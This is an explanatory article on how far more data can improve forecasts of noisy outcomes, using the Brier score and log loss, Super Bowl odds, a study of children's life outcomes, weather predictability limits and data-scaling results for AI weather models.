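# How Much More Data Improves Forecasts of Noisy Outcomes

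## How forecasts are scored and what more data can change

A forecast puts numbers on an outcome that nobody can yet observe, such as tomorrow's temperature, the winner of an election, or the year a technology arrives. More data usually improves a forecast, but when the outcome is noisy, meaning that it stays uncertain however much anyone knows beforehand, each addition tends to help less than the one before. How fast the gains shrink, and how much error remains once they are almost zero, depend on the outcome and the kind of data added.

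Before Super Bowl LX, the American football championship game of February 8, 2026, analysts had followed both teams, the Seattle Seahawks and the New England Patriots, through a full season and the playoffs. On the morning of the game, the betting odds in Sports Illustrated's *Seahawks vs Patriots Odds to Win 2026 Super Bowl* implied a 70.41 percent chance for Seattle. That is slightly too high, because bookmakers build a margin into both prices. The earlier odds in theScore's *Seahawks favored over Patriots in Super Bowl LX* implied 69.7 percent for Seattle and 33.9 percent for New England, which add up to 103.6 percent. Dividing Seattle's figure by that total gives it a chance of about 67 percent. Seattle won, 29–13. Could more data have brought the forecast much closer to certainty, and if so, which data?

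### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Seattle 70 percent scored (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and would have scored 0.49 if New England had won. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

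To see why this rule works, let p be the true probability of the event and q the forecast. With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The quantity p(1 − p) is the irreducible error. It does not contain q, so no choice of forecast can change it. The quantity (q − p)² is the estimation error, which comes from stating something other than the true probability. It is zero only when q = p. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses this result to argue that agents cannot gain by misreporting their beliefs.

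If Seattle's true chance was 70 percent, the irreducible error was 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who said 60 percent could expect a score of 0.22. One who said 90 percent could expect 0.25, the same as someone who said 50 percent. Zero is the wrong target because even the true probabilities have an expected score above zero if any of the events is uncertain. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) includes a proof of this.

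A single game is almost no evidence of who forecasts better. If the favourite has a 70 percent chance of winning, a forecaster who says 60 percent still scores better than one who says 70 percent in the three games out of ten that the favourite loses. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.01 per game, and it takes roughly 340 such games for that advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling skill from luck.

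Forecasters have to estimate p, because they "do not and can never know the 'true' probabilities", as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in prediction tournaments, puts it. The simplest way is to count. Suppose a forecaster finds n past games in which the favourite's chance was also 70 percent, and uses the share that the favourites won as the forecast. That share varies around 0.7 with variance 0.21/n, which is also the expected estimation error. Ten games add 0.021 to the irreducible 0.21, and a hundred add 0.0021. With five games or fewer, counting does worse than always forecasting 50 percent. Going from ten games to a hundred improves the expected score by 0.019, and the next nine hundred games improve it by only about 0.002. No number of such games can bring the expected score below 0.21.

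Now suppose the forecaster also learns one fact about each game, perhaps whether the favourite's quarterback is fit, that splits the games into two equal groups. The favourite wins 90 percent of the time in one group and 50 percent in the other. The overall rate is still 70 percent, but the irreducible error is now 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. Knowing this fact reduces the error by 0.04, about nineteen times as much as a forecaster with a hundred past games could gain from an infinite number of further ones.

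Using the fact raises estimation error from 0.21/n to 0.34/n, because the forecaster must now learn two frequencies from the same archive. With ten past games, the expected score still falls from 0.231 to 0.204. A useless fact, such as whether the game falls on an even date, would double the estimation error and leave the irreducible error unchanged. With ten games, the expected score would then be 0.252, slightly worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

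### Which data reduces which error

"More data" can thus mean several different things, and they do not act on the same part of the score.

| What the forecaster adds | Irreducible error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| More past cases | No change | Falls, if the cases are comparable |
| More variables per case | Falls, if they bear on the outcome | Can rise, since there is more to learn |
| More precise measurement | Falls | Can fall too, if past records also improve |
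| More forecasters with the same information | No change | Falls as individual errors cancel; a shared bias stays |
| More forecasters with different information | Can fall | Usually falls |
| Later information | Falls on average | No direct effect |

The condition on past cases matters in practice. If football has changed and the true win rate for favourites in the archive was 65 percent, the estimate from counting past wins settles at 0.65, and more archive data will not remove the resulting error of 0.0025.

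Sociologists have faced the trade-off between cases and variables on a large scale. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, followed up a contest in which hundreds of researchers used a long-running American study of families to predict children's school grades at age 15. The training data covered 2,121 children, with 12,942 variables for each, gathered between birth and age nine. The best entry reached an R² of 0.19, where 0 is as accurate as predicting the average grade for every child and 1 is perfect prediction.

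Squared error splits in the same way for grades, which are quantities rather than yes-or-no events. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data, and estimation error, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error, is the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for such people. (For quantities, researchers often report the root mean squared error, or RMSE, which is the square root of the average squared error, because it has the same units as the outcome.) Data on more children would shrink only the estimation error. More variables would shrink the irreducible error but might raise the estimation error, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, a model would have 500,500 quantities to estimate.

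We cannot tell from an R² of 0.19 how the remaining error divides between the two. To find its sources, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They chose many whose children had done far better or worse than the best entry predicted, so the interviews are evidence of what kinds of cause exist but not of how common each one is. A girl the researchers call Lola had a grade average of 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. A neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had supplied an address for a better school. No variable covered this help, which suggests a need for more variables. Hennessey's average was 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71, and her case suggests a need for better measurement. Asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose "not very close", the lowest of four options. That answer could not distinguish an ordinary cool relationship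 from one in which her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Precision matters even more in weather forecasting, where small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere grow with time.

Adding forecasters works differently, and the benefit depends on what they know. If one says 60 percent and another 80 percent when the truth is 70, each forecast has an expected score of 0.22, and their average has one of 0.21. If both say 80 percent, averaging changes nothing, and adding a hundred more people with the same lean wouldn't help, a problem election polls can also have. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling* (2023) summarises work by Satopää and colleagues that separates bias (a consistent lean), noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome) and information (how far the forecasts move with the outcome). Averaging reduces noise but does not necessarily remove bias or add information.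 *Partial Information Framework* (2015), on combining estimates from diverse sources, therefore proposes removing bias before combining them.

Averaging can also lose information that forecasters have. If two people both start from 50 percent and each has a separate clue that moves them to 70, their average is 70. Someone with both clues would say about 84 percent if the clues are independent given the result, because each clue multiplies the odds by 7/3. The same distinctions apply to language models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), versions of a model trained under different scoring rules improved by similar amounts overall, but in different ways. Training on the Brier score gave the largest gain in information and little from noise reduction, while training on the logarithmic score produced the least noisy forecasts.

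Some outcomes depend on events that happen after the data are collected. Another child, Charles, did poorly in the one term that counted because he was taking his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. That happened after the last survey, so no question asked when he was nine could have captured it. Forecasts can change as later information arrives. After the first playoff round, the Seahawks' odds of winning the championship were +275, which implies a probability of about 27 percent. By the morning of the final, the implied probability was 70 percent.

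By then p(1 − p) had risen slightly, from 0.20 to 0.21. New information lowers irreducible error on average, but not every time. If Seattle had a 27 percent chance of winning the title and a 70 percent chance of winning the final once there, it had about a 38 percent chance of reaching the final. In the other 62 percent of cases, Seattle would have been eliminated and no error would remain, so the average over both cases is about 0.08.

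### The same limit in terms of information

Information theory reaches the same split from another direction. Logarithmic loss scores a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. For a 70 percent event and a forecaster who says 70, the expected loss is 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and this minimum is the entropy of the event. The conditional entropy is the average entropy left once the forecaster has some particular body of information. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, writes the expected log loss of any forecast as

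conditional entropy + approximation error,

where the approximation error measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the best ones available given that information. It corresponds to estimation error, and conditional entropy to irreducible error.

In the football example, knowing about the quarterback lowers the conditional entropy from 0.611 to 0.509 nats, so no method could gain more than 0.102 nats from that fact. A bigger model or more computing power can reduce only the approximation error. In Catt's words, going further "requires enriching the information set, not the model class". Catt acknowledges that the identity comes from earlier work on climate predictability. The paper's contribution is to apply it at each lead time, with sometimes unintuitive results. In a simulated monthly series with a yearly cycle, the latest value carries 0.14 nats of information about the next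 month, almost none about the month half a year ahead, and 0.49 about the same month next year.

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, therefore advises estimating how much information the data hold at each lead time before building any model, and working only on lead times where there is enough to be useful. This estimate is reliable when the data consist of a few recent values, but with many variables it can take as much work as the modelling it was meant to guide. The bound is exact in theory, but it is often hard to locate in practice.

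Any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities has such a floor, as Waghmare and Ziegel show, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, forecasts of 90 percent and 50 percent have the same expected Brier score. The 90 percent forecast has a worse expected logarithmic loss, 0.765 against 0.693, because that rule heavily penalizes it when the event doesn't happen.

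### Calibration, discrimination and baselines

Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen. Discrimination is the degree to which a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. In the example, the person who says 70 percent before every game is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate. The person who says 90 or 50 percent depending on the quarterback is equally well calibrated and scores 0.17 instead of 0.21. Someone who knows about the quarterback but still says 70 percent is also calibrated and has an estimation error of 0.04, so good calibration does not prove that a forecaster has used the available information.

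Improving calibration can make forecasts worse. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a method that replaces an image classifier's stated probabilities with the observed frequencies in a few broad bins. On a standard set of small photographs, one version cut miscalibration to a seventh of its former level. But it also blurred distinctions the classifiers had made correctly, so the Brier score more than doubled and accuracy fell from 95 to 89 percent.

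A baseline is a simple forecast used to measure gains, and the choice of baseline affects how large a gain looks. The score of 0.17 is a 19 percent improvement on always saying 70 percent and a 32 percent improvement on always saying 50 percent. Raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, always stating the correct base rate b gives an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen 5 percent of the time. On an even mixture of the two, predicting every rare event perfectly improves the average only from 0.149 to 0.125.

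### Irreducible relative to what?

Seattle's 70 percent was at best the right number for somebody who knew what bettors knew that morning, not a fixed property of the game. A team doctor might have had a different number and a different irreducible error, and both forecasts could have been right. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that claims of unpredictability are conditional on an information set, and become misleading when that condition is left out.

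Yan and Rahal use "irreducible" more strictly than Lundberg and colleagues do. They apply it only to error that would survive perfect measurement of everything relevant, so they count the error caused by the badly worded survey question Hennessey was asked as reducible. Lundberg and colleagues count it as irreducible, because no algorithm could have recovered from her answer what the question had failed to ask. Both groups agree about what happened but hold different information fixed. Lundberg and colleagues' definition is more useful for measuring gains from data, because it refers to information that somebody actually has. The stricter definition describes a limit that, on Yan and Rahal's account, nobody can know they have reached. Whether a long failure to improve is evidence of such a limit is a harder question.

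Changing the question also changes the irreducible error, even without new data. A person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for three elections from now. Similarly, predicting whether someone will have a child is a different problem from predicting when they will.

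## Weather: what better observations buy

Weather forecasters know the physical laws that govern the outcome, unlike people who forecast football. Equations describe how air moves and how its heat and moisture change, and a computer can step them forward from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Forecast errors come from mistakes in that estimate, which grow as the forecast runs, and from faults in the computer model. Better observations reduce the mistakes in the estimate. Researchers can also reduce the starting error artificially and rerun the same forecast, so they can measure with unusual precision how much forecasts improve when measurements are more precise.

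### How a physics-based forecast works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European states run jointly, collects about 800 million observations a day from satellites, aircraft, balloons, buoys and ground stations. Its physics-based model uses about 60 million of them, according to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Because these observations still leave gaps, forecasters estimate the present state of the atmosphere by starting from the previous forecast for the current hour and correcting it towards the new observations. They give more weight to whichever source has the smaller expected error. This step, called data assimilation, supplies the initial conditions for the next forecast.

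The model divides the atmosphere into a grid, with points 9 km apart at ECMWF, and computes how wind, temperature and moisture change at every point over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches day 15. ECMWF also runs the model 50 more times from slightly different starting conditions, a set of runs called an ensemble. The starting conditions differ by roughly the likely error in the estimate of the present state. If it rains in London on Friday in 35 of the 50 runs, the raw forecast chance of rain is 70 percent.

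The runs in an ensemble start close together, then drift apart until they differ as much as randomly chosen days from the same season. After that, the ensemble gives forecasters no more information than past averages for the time of year, the usual baseline for weather.

### A day per decade

A standard test of weather forecasts uses the 500 hPa height, the altitude (around 5.5 km) at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from normal with the observed ones, and count a forecast as useful while the correlation stays above 60 percent. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the useful range of ECMWF's forecasts at around 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier, a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane forecasts have improved at a similar pace. In 2016 the average error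 of a five-day Atlantic track forecast was smaller than that of a two-day forecast in 1990.

How much forecasts have improved recently depends on the score used. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that the RMSE of six-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height reached its lowest value yet in both hemispheres in the year to July 2025. The share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent over twenty years. But the lead time at which the single main forecast drops below a stricter 80 percent correlation showed no clear recent improvement, partly because year-to-year swings in the weather hide small changes. The average error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone position fell to a record low of just under 150 km, but five-day forecasts showed no such gain.

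Part of this progress came from an upgrade in November 2024. It improved the ensemble's upper-air scores by several percent, which Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, call the largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011. The next upgrade went into service in May 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports tests made before then, in which most surface scores changed by 1 to 5 percent. Ensemble forecasts of temperature improved outside the tropics, while those of wind and rain became 1 to 3 percent worse.

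### Which observations have helped

ERA5 makes it possible to estimate how much of this record comes from better observations, because it applies a frozen version of ECMWF's model and assimilation method to decades of past data. Forecasts that start from ERA5 can improve over the years only if the observations improve or the weather happens to become easier to predict. *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, by Craig and Selz, compares these forecasts with ECMWF's operational ones. Between 2002 and 2018, the operational forecasts gained 1.1 days of lead time on the 80 percent test, and the frozen system gained 0.3 days. The growth of the observing network therefore accounts for about a quarter of the gain, and better models and better use of the data account for the rest. The true share from observations may be somewhat higher, since a frozen system may make poor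 use of instruments that came after it.

Satellites improved forecasts most where other instruments were few. Balloons and ground stations are sparser in the southern hemisphere than in the northern, and southern forecasts used to be clearly worse. Satellites now cover the south densely, and forecasts for the two hemispheres are almost equally good in Zhang and colleagues' record of ECMWF scores.

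To rank kinds of observation, forecasters can run the whole system a second time without one kind and compare the errors. ECMWF set up such a run for drifting ocean buoys, covering 1 December 2025 to 28 February 2026. These runs take a lot of computing, so forecasting centres also use a method that needs less and estimates, within a single run, how much each observation reduced the error of a short forecast. By this measure, the buoys were important for forecasts one day ahead, even though ECMWF uses only their readings of surface pressure. According to ECMWF's training material (2021), this second method works only for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead and does not show what would happen without a data type, because other instruments may fill part of the gap.

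Errors in one region can worsen forecasts for distant ones. Ingleby (2021), in *The importance of additional surface-based observations in data-sparse regions*, notes that researchers have traced poor six-day forecasts for Europe to errors over Canada and the tropical east Pacific. ECMWF has therefore tested how adding observations would affect forecasts. ECMWF's *Impact experiments support initiative for more weather observations* describes eight scenarios with simulated balloon and surface-pressure readings in places such as Africa and the Pacific. The more observations a scenario included, the more forecast uncertainty fell, particularly over land, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Closing data gaps improves global forecasts*. These reductions are predictions that only real instruments can confirm.

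The benefit of new data also fades with lead time. The November 2024 upgrade was the first to feed air temperatures from weather stations into ECMWF's main assimilation. This and the upgrade's other changes improved winter temperature forecasts in the northern hemisphere by 11 percent at one day ahead and 2 percent at ten days, on a score that extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. Old observations lose value too. Craig and Selz estimate that a forecast draws on only the last four or five days of data, because each round of assimilation dilutes what earlier ones contributed.

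### What a tenfold improvement would buy

Suppose that errors double every d days. An initial error e₀ then grows to e₀ × 2^(t/d) after t days. If a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some size E, its useful lead time is

T = d × log₂(E/e₀).

Cutting e₀ by a factor of k adds d × log₂(k) days, whatever the value of E. A tenfold cut adds about 3.3d days, or about 5 days if d = 1.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

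By this arithmetic, every further tenfold cut in the initial error adds another 5 days, and the range of forecasts has no limit. But each added day takes more observations than the last. Suppose that, at one spot in the atmosphere, the first guess and every observation are equally accurate and have independent errors. Combining the first guess with n observations then multiplies the error by 1/√(1 + n). Three observations halve the error and add 1.5 days, and fifteen quarter it and add 3 days. A tenfold cut takes 99 observations, and a hundredfold cut takes 9,999. Real systems do somewhat better, because a better starting state today also improves tomorrow's first guess.

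### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that even unlimited precision might not extend forecasts indefinitely. The atmosphere contains motions of every size, and errors in the smaller ones double faster. An error in a single cloud soon spoils the forecast of its surroundings, then of features twice as large, and so on up to storm systems thousands of kilometres across. Finer observations confine the starting error to smaller features, but errors at those scales grow so quickly that this adds little time to the forecast.

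In an example with invented numbers, an error takes two days to spread from features 1,000 km wide to features 2,000 km wide, and each step below that takes 63 percent as long as the step above it. If forecasters observe everything down to 1,000 km, they have two days before the error reaches 2,000 km. Observing down to 500 km adds 1.26 days, down to 250 km another 0.79, and down to 125 km another 0.50. Each halving of the smallest observed width needs about four times as many observations over the same area. Even perfect observations of every scale would give only 2/(1 − 0.63), or 5.4 days in total.

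The 63 percent comes from how energy varies with scale. An eddy of width L breaks up in roughly the time its own winds take to cross it. In ordinary turbulence, energy falls with wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit of distance) as k^(−5/3), which makes the crossing time proportional to L^(2/3). Halving L therefore multiplies the crossing time by 2^(−2/3), or 0.63. If energy falls as k^(−3), the crossing time is the same at every scale, so each halving adds as much time as the last and the total has no limit. Lorenz found a finite limit for flows whose energy falls off more slowly than k^(−3). Zhang and colleagues cite growing evidence that errors in the real atmosphere behave like the k^(−5/3) case at scales of tens to hundreds of kilometres.

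Lorenz warned that his result rested on assumptions "which cannot be rigorously defended", and he was reluctant to name a maximum range without a safety factor, according to the review *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*. Joseph Smagorinsky, a pioneer of computer forecasting, concluded from other experiments that the limit for large weather systems was at least three weeks.

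### Testing the limit in full-scale models

Zhang and colleagues looked for the limit of weather prediction with twin experiments. Researchers run one model several times from almost identical initial conditions and time how long the runs take to become as different as the weather on two randomly chosen days. Every run uses the same model, so the runs diverge only because of the small differences at the start, not because of model error.

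Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's 9 km model, which has more than 900 million grid points, to run ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. One set of ensembles started with initial errors typical of today's forecasts, and the other with errors a tenth as large. The spread levelled off after 10 to 12 days in the first set and after 14 to 15 days in the second. They conclude that a tenfold cut in initial error could extend the current 10-day forecast range by up to 5 days.

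A 15-day forecast for 8 January 2016 illustrates the limit of predictability. The run started with only a tenth of today's initial error, yet it put northern Europe slightly above normal temperatures and most of the United States in extreme cold. Northern Europe was in fact unusually cold that day, and most of the United States was near normal or slightly warm.

To check that the limit was not specific to ECMWF's model, the researchers repeated the test on a new American one from the Next-Generation Global Prediction System (NGGPS) programme. Its 3 km grid is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly, while coarser models have to approximate them. The researchers had enough computing time for only one pair of ten-day runs, but the error growth was within the range of the ECMWF runs.

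They also fitted a formula to the growth. With ε for the squared error as a share of its maximum, the rate of growth is

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

The term aε gives ordinary exponential growth, and the last factor slows it near the maximum. The constant b stands for error that keeps arriving from small scales even when ε is zero. Early in a forecast, the error takes approximately (1/a) × ln[(aε + b)/(aε₀ + b)] to grow from ε₀ to ε. With any positive b, this time is finite even for a perfect start, whereas with b at zero it would increase without bound as ε₀ shrank. In the fitted curves, cutting the initial squared error to one ten-billionth of its maximum gained perhaps hours, or only minutes, beyond the tenfold cut.

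Practical predictability is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather given realistic errors in the starting conditions and the model. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead they could predict it if both were nearly perfect. Observations ten times as accurate as today's could reduce the error in forecasts for days 10 to 15, which is irreducible with current observations.

In 2020, the meteorologists Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh argued that the starting errors were unrealistic because Zhang's team had left out the fast-growing disturbances and the allowance for model error that ECMWF includes in its real ensembles. They also suspected that shrinking every error tenfold had helped most in the tropics and at large scales, where the errors are biggest, and that this explained much of the gain elsewhere.

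Sun, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, compared their runs with an archive of ECMWF's operational ensembles for the same summer dates. The operational errors grew faster than theirs for about two days and then at almost the same rate, so the omissions could hardly change a limit near day 10. They called the point about the tropics speculative, and cited work in which tiny errors grew in much the same way whatever scale they started at. They conceded more about model error, writing that better observations alone would "surely not achieve" the 5 days and that the model would have to improve as well. They also acknowledged that the estimate might change once global grids become finer than about 1 km.

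That concession means the 5 days may not all come from better instruments. Craig and Selz roughly estimate the separate gains from a better model and better initial conditions, using a measure that gives shorter ranges than Zhang's. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts reach about 7 days. A perfect model with today's initial conditions would reach 8.5, and adding nearly perfect initial conditions would extend that to 13. On these figures, improving the initial conditions could add about three times as many days as improving the model.

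### Where the gains stop

In *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022) reduced the initial uncertainty in steps, to 50, 20, 10 and 0.1 percent of its present size, to find where improvement runs out. They used the German weather model ICON on a 40 km grid, with a random element to represent thunderstorms too small for the grid. At each step they ran five forecasts from each of 12 dates between October 2016 and September 2017. The full reduction extended the range of useful forecasts by 4 or 5 days. Nearly all of that gain came from reducing the uncertainty to 10 percent, and the last hundredfold cut added very little.

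| Cut in initial error | Gain if errors always doubled in 1.5 days | Gain in weather models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.5 days | About 1 day (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 50 percent | 1.5 days | About 2 days (Zhang and colleagues) |
| 90 percent | 5 days | Up to 5 days (Zhang and colleagues); 4 to 5 days (Selz and colleagues) |
| 99.9 percent | 15 days | Little more than for 90 percent (Selz and colleagues) |

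In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gain from halving the error shrinks before the total reduction reaches 90 percent. The first halving adds 2 days to the forecast. If every halving did the same, a tenfold cut would add 6.6 days, more than their figures show.

Selz and colleagues attributed the end of these gains to a change in what drives error growth. At today's level of error, large-scale winds drive most of the growth, and the simple doubling rule is a fair guide. Below about a tenth of that level, heat from water condensing in thunderclouds drives the early growth, which is so fast that a smaller starting error hardly delays it. When the researchers switched off the random element in the model's clouds, predictability lengthened by 5 to 10 percent, but only in the runs with small initial errors. A coarse model without such an element would therefore overestimate how far ahead the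 weather can be predicted.

Both studies rest on few dates. Craig and Selz (2025), in *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts*, ran 20-member ensembles from 183 dates, every fourth day for two years, with initial errors at 100, 10 and 1 percent. Errors grew fast for only about a day, after which the large-scale winds again controlled the growth rate. As a result, the regions and seasons with good forecasts today also have the most room for improvement. That room was larger in the tropics than in the middle latitudes, and in the northern hemisphere it was much larger in winter than in summer. Craig and Selz call these results preliminary because they had not yet tested them for statistical significance. They also found that the AI weather models they tried did not reproduce the fast stage, which matters for recent claims of skill beyond 30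 days.

### Thunderstorms and long averages

Two weeks is a limit for large weather systems. Zhang and colleagues measured how long their runs with a tenth of today's error took to lose all skill at each size of feature:

| Width of the feature | Limit |
|---|---|
| Under 200 km | Less than 3 days |
| Under 400 km | Less than 5 days |
| Under 1,000 km | Less than 10 days |

These limits are for winds about 5.5 km up, and Zhang and colleagues expect much shorter ones for rain at a given moment. A forecaster may know four days ahead that a front will cross a region on Thursday but not which towns will get a thunderstorm. Tornadoes are only hundreds of metres across, and Sun and colleagues think nobody should ever expect a model to predict a day ahead where one will form.

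Forecasts of averages can remain useful beyond two weeks. An ensemble may still beat the seasonal baseline on whether the week after next will be warmer than usual, although it cannot predict the weather on a particular day that week. ECMWF's forecasts of unusually cold winter weeks 12 to 18 days ahead have for years beaten the assumption that the first week's pattern will persist. Its forecasts for 19 to 32 days ahead have begun to do so only recently, partly because recent winters had few long spells of unchanging weather, which made that assumption easier to beat.

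## Weather: what AI models trained on past records changed

Better observations tell forecasters more about today's atmosphere. In the past few years, forecasters have also gained from records of how past weather developed. Most AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of these records how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours, and they contain no equations of motion.

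Most of these networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction (or reanalysis) of past weather. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) count about 350,000 hourly snapshots from 1979 to 2022. They use 71 quantities from each, such as wind and temperature at various heights, at about a million grid points.

### How the models make a forecast

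GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, six hours later. During training, a program computes the average squared error between that prediction and ERA5 over all places and variables. It then adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the error slightly smaller, and repeats this over decades of snapshots. To forecast ten days ahead, forecasters run the model 40 times, feeding each output back in as input.

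Huawei's Pangu-Weather forecasts from a single snapshot of the atmosphere. It consists of four networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Users normally combine them to reach the time they want in as few steps as possible.

Forecasting by finding a past day that closely resembles today and seeing what followed would require about 10³⁰ years of records, according to one 1994 estimate. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give several reasons why 40 years can be enough for a neural network. It learns a smooth rule for one short time step, so it doesn't need a past day with nearly the same weather across the whole globe. It can also apply what it learned from an event in one region to similar events elsewhere. More surprisingly, they argue that the coarseness of the training data helps.

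### Gains over physics-based forecasts

ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in February 2025, and added an AI ensemble that July. According to Haiden and Chevallier, AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 percent below those of the physics-based model. For rain, the improvement of about 10 percent is equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. If rain forecasts normally improve by about a day per decade, as forecasts of the large-scale pattern have, that equals five to ten years of progress. Version 2, released in 2026, also predicts ocean waves, and ECMWF reports wave-height errors around 10 percent below those of the physics-based system.

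AI models achieved this without knowing more about the present state of the atmosphere. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that they still depend on physics-based models for their starting states. So at least this 5 to 15 percent was estimation error rather than irreducible error, because the starting state already contained information that the physics-based model had not fully used.

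The AI system does worse than the physics-based model in some respects. It predicts the position of tropical cyclones better but underestimates their strength. It also uses a coarser grid, 31 km compared with 9 km, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail.

Training on squared error also tends to blur forecasts. If a storm is equally likely to hit either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error puts a half-strength storm in both. Blurring does not explain the whole gain, because ECMWF's AI ensemble also beats the physics-based ensemble on a score based on the full range of runs.

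AI models also struggle with unprecedented weather. The University of Chicago's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes a study in which neural networks could not forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. In a separate comparison, physics-based models did better than AI models on record-breaking extremes. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, a co-author of that comparison calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

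### What more training data buys

In 2026 two teams measured how much AI weather models gain from more data. In many fields of AI, a network's error falls with the amount of training data along a curve called a power law,

L(D) = α × D^(−β).

Here L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), D is the amount of data, α is a constant, and the exponent β sets how fast the loss falls. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, fitted this curve to five models. They trained all five on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020 and tested their six-hour forecasts on 2021. Because their loss is a squared error, the RMSE falls more slowly than the loss.

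| Model | Exponent β | Cut in loss from ten times the data | Same cut as RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 69 percent | 44 percent |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 65 percent | 41 percent |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 63 percent | 39 percent |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 56 percent | 34 percent |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 54 percent | 32 percent |

Each tenfold increase in data cuts the remaining loss by the same percentage, so the absolute gains shrink. With Pangu-Weather's exponent, a loss of 1 falls to 0.37 with ten times the data and to 0.14 with a hundred times. In the football example, counting more past games reduced the estimation error with an exponent of 1, about twice that of the best of these models.

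Yu and colleagues' D is the total amount of data a network processes during training, not the number of distinct years of weather. A network can process ten times as much data by going through the same archive repeatedly, but collecting ten times as many years of equally good records would take about another 360 years.

Subramanian and colleagues tested what happens when networks have to train on the same archive many times. They trained one simple design at sizes from 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, with computing budgets that differed by a factor of a thousand. For each budget, they looked for the best compromise between training a large network on few snapshots and a small one on many. The best number of snapshots grew as the budget to the power 0.431, and the best network size as the budget to the power 0.584, so a budget ten times as large calls for 2.7 times as many snapshots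 and a network 3.8 times as large.

They then followed this rule to budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger than any used to fit it. These runs went through the training years about 6 and 14 times, and both ended with a higher loss than the rule had projected. The most likely cause was overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of the cases it has seen and so does worse on new ones. Training methods that discourage overfitting narrowed the gap between seen and new cases for the larger network, but its loss was still higher than projected. The researchers conclude, from two runs of one design, that "limited data quantity and diversity" is the most likely constraint. If they are right, the plateau is estimation error that another pass over the same 38 training years cannot remove, and it is not evidence of how predictable the weather is.

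Older years of training data may add little skill. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) compares a version of the AIFS trained on ERA5 from 1979 with one trained only from 1993. Skill was the same in the northern hemisphere and nearly the same in the southern. But both versions had also been trained further on data from 2016 to 2022, which strongly influenced the result and may have hidden a difference.

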